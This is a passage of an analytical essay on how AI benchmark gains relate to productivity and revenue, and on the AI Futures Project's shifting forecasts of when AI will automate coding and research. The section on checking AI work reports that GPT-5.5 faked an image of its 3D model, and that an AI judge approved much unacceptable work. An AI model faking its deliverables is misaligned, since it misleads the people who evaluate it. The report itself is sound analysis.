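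The RLI record has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark launched less than eight months earlier. This sixfold increase amounts to doubling about every three months, which matches METR's steepest estimate for the time horizon. Some of the increase came from better test conditions, because the budget per project rose from $30 to $150 for Fable 5 and a second AI agent now criticizes each draft. AI still fails 84.2% of the projects, down from 97.5%.

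Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* describes a debate between people who blame bottlenecks for AI's small economic effects and others who think intelligence itself brings diminishing returns. RLI's results are evidence against diminishing returns, because more capable models are still doing much better on projects that AI completes alone, with no human steps to slow it down.

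However, RLI also casts doubt on using time horizons in software to predict AI progress in other occupations. RLI projects that take people longer are no harder for the models. AI can finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, yet it can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and RLI to correlate with practical usefulness. But they caution that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can automate whole professions. For example, RLI excludes work that involves dealing directly with clients.

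### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's internal data may show a much larger gap between benchmarks and real work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam examines a chart of how often OpenAI's models completed research tasks with and without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Naam estimates that the 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes for January to July 2026, and that July was close to the average for the whole period.

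Naam uses the relationship between ECI scores and METR's time horizon to estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol should have an 80% horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

The evidence that the horizon stayed flat is weaker than the evidence that it was short. If it had doubled every four months, the July figure would have been about 1.6 times the seven-month average, or 24 minutes instead of 15. Changes in the tasks could hide an improvement of that size. As models improve, researchers may give them harder tasks that would take a person the same amount of time, which would keep the success rate down.

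AI that can complete only short tasks on its own can also help with longer ones. OpenAI says its automated "research intern" can now carry out tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. If people still have to step in often, AI should speed up research, but staff numbers and review time will continue to limit the pace. Naam notes a similar pattern at Anthropic, where AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

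### Checking and repairing AI's work

A model that succeeds half the time may save no time at all. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a worker spends 5 minutes writing instructions and 20 minutes checking the result. If it is wrong, she spends 10 minutes trying to repair it, gives up and does the task herself. At a 50% success rate, the average time is

5 + 20 + 0.5 × (10 + 60) = 60 minutes

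which is exactly as long as before. She could also skip the checking, but suppose each undetected failure later costs ten hours to fix.

| Success rate | Average time with checking | Average time without checking | Uplift from the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 305 minutes | 1.0x |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 125 minutes | 1.5x |
| 95% | 28.5 minutes | 35 minutes | 2.1x |
| 99% | 25.7 minutes | 11 minutes | 5.5x |

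Most of the gain comes when the model becomes reliable enough that a user can stop checking its work. This explanation predicts small or negative effects from early models and a sudden rise later, with the first large gains in work that is easy to check. The slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial and the rapid growth of revenue from AI coding tools are both consistent with this.

High reliability could take years to reach. METR's February curve for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about nine seconds. If the curve kept its shape and time horizons doubled every four months, reaching 99% on one-hour tasks would take nearly three more years. The nine-second figure is very rough, because METR has too few tasks to measure a 1% failure rate accurately.

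AI could shorten the wait by checking its own work, and RLI's critic agent improved results. But when the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the work the judge approved was unacceptable. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and an evaluator could only discover this by opening the 3D model. The judge had matched human ratings on the earlier AI models used to calibrate it, so checks that work for one generation of AI can fail for the next.

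### Delays while firms reorganize

Even reliable AI may take years to affect productivity statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a major new technology requires investment in training, new procedures and reorganization, most of which national accounts do not record as investment. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms make these investments and too high when the benefits arrive.

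Imagine a firm whose 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the firm's work around AI, so output falls to $9 million. The next year the ten return to their normal work, and the firm produces $12 million. Measured productivity would fall 10% and then rise 33%, although the firm was investing in the first year and ended up only 20% more productive than at the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the investments of this kind that accompanied computer hardware and software raises the level of US productivity in 2017 by 15.9%.

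The J-curve predicts that AI developers' revenue will rise before their customers' productivity does, as has happened so far. But the amount of growth it can hide is limited. Unrecorded investment would have to rise by about 1% of national output, or roughly $300 billion, to hide one percentage point of US productivity growth in a year, and by the same amount again to hide another point the next year. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $121 billion in September 2026, so firms would have to spend several dollars on reorganization for every dollar they spend on AI.

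In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy. They distinguish improving AI models from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and institutions changing how they work. Electric motors, for example, raised factory productivity only after owners had spent decades redesigning buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers require evidence of safety.

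Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that such counts include people who barely use it. This objection doesn't apply to revenue, which also reflects how much customers use AI, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 5.6x in a year.

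Fast revenue growth shows that firms sometimes buy AI quickly, but buying it is only the first step in the process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A large share of the spending is on programming, which needs little reorganization, and the two companies' combined revenue is still only about 0.1% of world output. If hospitals, courts or factories reorganized around AI within a few years of being able to do so, that would be strong evidence against the slow-diffusion argument.

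Productivity gains that lag behind AI progress need not arrive smoothly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* argues that a technology usually raises productivity in a burst once it becomes worth adopting for a particular use, and that the burst ends fairly quickly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers and found that AI had improved broadly and continuously across thousands of text-based tasks, with few sudden jumps. Steady progress could still produce bursts in particular uses, so whether national productivity rises smoothly would depend on how many uses become worthwhile at the same time.

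### Gains that sellers don't capture

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which can be much less than what it is worth to them. Suppose an AI model does a job that would otherwise cost a customer $100, and running the model costs the seller $5. A single seller could charge almost $100. If two sellers offer equally good models, each can win customers by undercutting the other until the price is close to $5. Revenue per job then falls by about 95%, although the model is just as useful and the customer now keeps nearly all the gain.

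If one of the sellers then releases a model whose work is worth $120, it can charge up to about $25, because customers can still get $100 of value from its rival for $5. Its revenue depends on its lead over the rival. If the rival catches up, the price falls back to about $5, and customers keep the extra $20 of value as well.

Competition should make AI's value to users grow faster than developers' revenue. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026, generative AI was giving US consumers $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they paid. That is almost six times the combined worldwide annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. Such estimates usually depend on what people say they would need to be paid to give up a product, so they are much less certain than sales figures.

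Low prices explain the gap between test results and revenue better than the gap between test results and productivity. When a company uses cheap AI to produce more with the same staff, the gain should appear in productivity statistics even if the AI developer earns almost nothing from it. Free help with a holiday plan or a school essay appears in neither productivity statistics nor AI revenue. Low prices therefore can't explain why measured productivity has grown so much more slowly than AI revenue.

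Competition has also not yet pushed prices close to the cost of serving customers. Anthropic, for example, had an 85% margin over that cost in the first half of 2026. If competition shrinks that margin, Anthropic's revenue could stagnate even as customers get more value from its models each year.

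## Forecasting models that link revenue and uplift to capability

Bottlenecks, delays and low prices make it hard to predict economic effects from test scores. The AI Futures Project has tried the reverse, using revenue and uplift to predict when AI will reach a given level of ability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 16, 2026) added both measures to a forecasting model that had relied on METR's time horizon.

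Some forecasts predict when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The time horizon is hard to use for this prediction because nobody knows how long a horizon the Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon's growth will keep speeding up.

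### Extrapolating uplift

The simplest version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, guessed that AI makes programmers at AI companies 2x as fast, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. If *u* is uplift now, *U* is uplift at the threshold and *d* is the doubling time, then

months until the threshold = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

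The benefit has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. Other plausible inputs move the date considerably.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at threshold | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 7 months | 20x | February 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
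| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | Spring 2030 |

The 4x figure comes from Anthropic's staff survey, and the 1.04x figure from METR's follow-up trial, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. The surveys alone would give a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. The 32x figure is the median in the group's full model, which Kokotajlo considers slightly too high.

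A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post raises a more basic objection to the threshold, asking how a speed-up of any size can show that a company no longer needs programmers. If AI does 95% of a job instantly and a person does the rest, uplift is 20x, but the company might still finish nothing without its programmers. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which is part of what a forecast of full automation needs to establish.

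### Revenue as a function of the ECI

The revenue method fits an exponential curve to the ECI and the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, according to the AI Futures Project, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If the index rises by *E* points, then

revenue growth = 10^(*E*/15)

Each additional point of capability raises revenue by about 17%, so revenue doubles every 4.5 points. The forecasters extend this curve to guess how much the leading developer will earn when the Automated Coder arrives.

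The figure of 15 points fits Anthropic much better than it fits the rest of the industry. The table below uses run rates from the end of 2024 to September or October 2026, and assumes the ECI rose 15 points a year throughout.

| Revenue series | Growth | ECI points per tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 81x | 14 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined | 19x | 21 |
| Whichever of the two was larger at each date | 15x | 24 |
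| OpenAI | 9x | 27 |

A curve for the leading developer should use the third series, because OpenAI was much larger than Anthropic in 2024. The forecasters partly corrected for this by assuming that Anthropic's growth would slow to between 5x and 7x a year from August 2026, which amounts to tenfold growth for every 18 to 21 points.

The forecasters were surprised that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs first and calculated the dates afterwards. But the forecasters acknowledge in a footnote that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

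The methods leave plenty of room for such a bias. If revenue grows 5x to 7x a year, raising the guess for revenue at the threshold tenfold delays the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by 14 to 17 months. To match the May 2028 date from the uplift example, the leading developer would have to earn roughly $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion a year by then, up from $65 billion in July 2026. No company has sold AI on that scale, so the guess can't be checked against past data. All three methods also use the same projections of computing power and algorithmic progress to turn a required ability into a date, so an error in those projections would shift all three dates together.

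The forecasters gave different median dates for the Automated Coder even though the methods agreed. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, partly because the full model lets AI speed up its own development. Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

### Testing the fit on Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic can be used to test the revenue curve. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. If an AECI point is worth as much as an ECI point, the curve implies that Anthropic's revenue should have grown 86x in the following year.

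| Measure of progress | Points a year | Predicted revenue growth |
|---|---|---|
| ECI of the best model | 15 | 10x |
| AECI, METR's lowest alternative estimate | 16.5 | 13x |
| AECI, estimate before METR added the newest internal models | 25.5 | 50x |
| AECI, METR's main estimate | 29 | 86x |

Anthropic's run rate rose about 12x, from nearly $7 billion in October 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026. Growth of 86x would have taken it to around $600 billion. The ordinary ECI predicts the year's growth fairly well, and so does the AECI if METR's lowest estimate is right. With METR's main estimate, the AECI's prediction is far off.

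The curve fails over single quarters, even with the ordinary ECI. Anthropic's revenue growth in the last quarter of 2025 implies progress of 10 points a year, compared with 22 and 23 in the next two quarters and 10 again in the third quarter of 2026. The benchmark results show no sign that progress doubled for six months and then halved.

The forecasters assumed growth of 5x to 7x a year. Starting from a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, that implies $97 billion to $106 billion at the end of October. The actual figure was $81 billion, well below that range, but three months is too short a period to reject a multi-year forecast, especially as the July figure came from press reports.

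### Possible explanations for the shortfall

Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year both when the AECI was rising by 15 points and when it was rising by 29, so no single exponential curve fits both periods. The forecasters fitted their revenue curve to a different index, the ECI, and a point on one need not be worth a point on the other. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the ECI at the top end. But changing the value of a point would not make one curve fit both periods, and Anthropic's revenue should, if anything, follow the AECI more closely, because the company mostly sells models for agentic and coding work.

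Unreleased models are a better explanation, because they raise the AECI but earn nothing. Zvi reports that the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Leaving them out still gives predicted growth of 50x. A general delay between scores and revenue would lower the prediction further, but with a four-month delay the curve still predicts 42x for the year to October 2026. Lowering the prediction to 12x takes a delay of about eleven months. With a delay that long, revenue growth should have stayed near 10x a year until the autumn of 2026, but it jumped early in the year.

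Limited computing capacity could also have held revenue down. In the spring, Todd calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown at an annual rate of 81x in the first three months of 2026, almost exactly the pace the curve predicts from the AECI. He doubted that pace could last because there was not enough computing power. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing rose about fivefold in the year to the third quarter. For revenue to grow 86x, each dollar of that spending would have had to bring in about 17 times as much revenue as before, but it brought in 2.5 times as much.

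This makes 86x look unattainable, however good the models were. It explains less about the third quarter of 2026, when computing costs grew faster than revenue. It also weakens the forecasting method, because revenue then depends on the supply of chips as well as what the models can do. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the curve ignores the share of computing power that serves customers and the profit margin on that share.

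### Why rising series fit each other

The close fit between revenue and the ECI before 2026 is weak evidence of a causal link, because any two quantities that grow steadily over the same period will correlate. Suppose the ECI rises 15 points a year and a bakery chain's sales double every year. Sales would then double with every 15-point rise in the ECI, and a formula based on this relationship would forecast sales correctly for as long as both trends continued, even if language models had no effect on them.

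While both series stay on trend, even thirty monthly readings contain little more information than the two growth rates. The data become more informative when one series changes pace, because a causal link implies that the other should respond.

Epoch AI dates one such change to April 2024, when the ECI's rise sped up from about 8 points a year to 15. On the fitted curve, revenue growth should have risen from 3.4x a year to 10x. But You and Bye note that OpenAI's growth fell from more than 10x in 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch, to about 3x in 2024. A new way of using the models apparently affected revenue more in those years than the pace of benchmark progress did. The AECI's change in October 2025 is more consistent with a causal link, because Anthropic's revenue surged soon afterwards, but the surge ended while scores kept rising.

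Comparing developers at the same date removes the shared trend. The AI Futures Project cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind on the ECI, or roughly 9 points. If ability alone determined revenue, a developer that far behind would earn about a quarter of the leader's revenue, or more than $5 billion a year at the end of 2025. You and Bye report that every dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic had revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. This does not contradict the forecasters' curve, which covers only the leading company, but it suggests that revenue depends heavily on being ahead of rivals, as well as on price and access to customers.

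Changes in access to particular models would give stronger evidence. When Anthropic switched off its top models for 19 days in June 2026, some customers lost a model they had been using and others did not. Comparing the two groups' spending before and after would show what the better model was worth to those who lost it, since general market growth would affect both groups alike. Developers could learn the same thing by giving a new model to randomly chosen customers a few weeks early.

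### Growth from better models and growth from diffusion

You and Bye separate revenue growth due to better models from growth due to diffusion. They argue that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people and firms adopted existing models. They suggest that if scores and revenue both grow quickly for another year and combined revenue passes $300 billion, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stopped.

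Separating diffusion from model improvement matters for forecasting because diffusion normally slows after a few years. Suppose the ECI rises 15 points a year and revenue grows 10x a year, with diffusion contributing a factor of 3 and better models a factor of about 3.3. Fitting a curve of revenue against the ECI to those years attributes the whole 10x to the 15-point rise. Once everyone who might want AI has it, another 15 points would multiply revenue by only 3.3. Three more years of progress would then raise revenue about 37-fold, compared with the curve's prediction of 1,000-fold.

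Saturation may come later if growth follows the stacked S-curves that You and Bye describe, but revenue totals look the same in both cases until growth slows. A long period without better models would show how much diffusion contributes, because any growth in that period would have to come from diffusion or from changes in price and capacity.

Young companies' growth also tends to slow as they get larger, for reasons unrelated to AI. As easy improvements run out and products mature, You and Bye would expect annual growth to follow a sequence such as 3x, then 2x, then 50%. The acceleration of 2026 was astonishing by that standard, and they treat each further year without a slowdown as evidence that AI differs from earlier technologies.

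Part of that acceleration probably came from adding two companies' revenue together. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so their combined growth moves towards 10x as Anthropic's share rises. If OpenAI grew 3.5x every year from $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, and Anthropic grew 10x every year from $1 billion, their combined revenue would grow 4.5x in the first year, 5.7x in the second and 7.4x in the third, even though neither company's growth rate had changed. Combined revenue actually grew 4.7x in 2025, and its growth over the first nine months of 2026 was equivalent to 6.4x a year.

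Todd wrote that the following months would show whether Anthropic would keep growing at nearly 10x a year once it could no longer grow by overtaking OpenAI, or would slow to OpenAI's rate. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 47% and OpenAI's nearly 50%, so the two rates converged, at least for that quarter.

Todd's argument that revenue is the hardest measure to game still holds despite this result, because a developer can train a model for a benchmark but cannot so easily make thousands of companies pay. High revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful. But revenue also depends on many things besides the models' ability, so a change in its growth is poor evidence that the models have changed.

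### The November forecast

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

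METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. From this, the forecasters calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7x as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

| Method in the November update | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
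|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the skill of choosing promising ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

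None of these methods uses revenue. The uplift method gives the latest date, and METR's findings hardly change the simple uplift calculation from August. The calculation from METR's pace suggested that progress at Anthropic implies a research uplift of about 2.5x in October 2026. If so, a 5-month doubling time leads to 20x in late April 2028, one month earlier than before. Coding uplift may be higher than research uplift, which would bring the date forward. But most of the change in the forecast comes from the faster benchmark progress shown by the AECI.

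The 1.7x figure is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3x or 3x. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, which is itself a guess, its contribution would be about 1.2x at the low end and 2.1x to 2.6x at the high end, depending on how one splits the speed-up. Some researchers expected an effect of about 1.2x for 2026, so a result at the low end would have been unremarkable.

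The group's earlier revisions are another reason for caution. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027, the group's scenario of rapid progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. His median had moved about two years in eight months, far more than the differences between methods that had seemed encouraging in August. Lifland and colleagues say they published the November update quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

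In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move such dates a lot. Naam rejects the extrapolations themselves in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict.

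Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, and METR's from Anthropic, so both could be right if Anthropic's models help its researchers more. Both could also be right about the same company, because AI that still fails long tasks on its own can speed up the people who supervise it. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work without human supervision, so Naam's measure is more relevant to forecasts of one.
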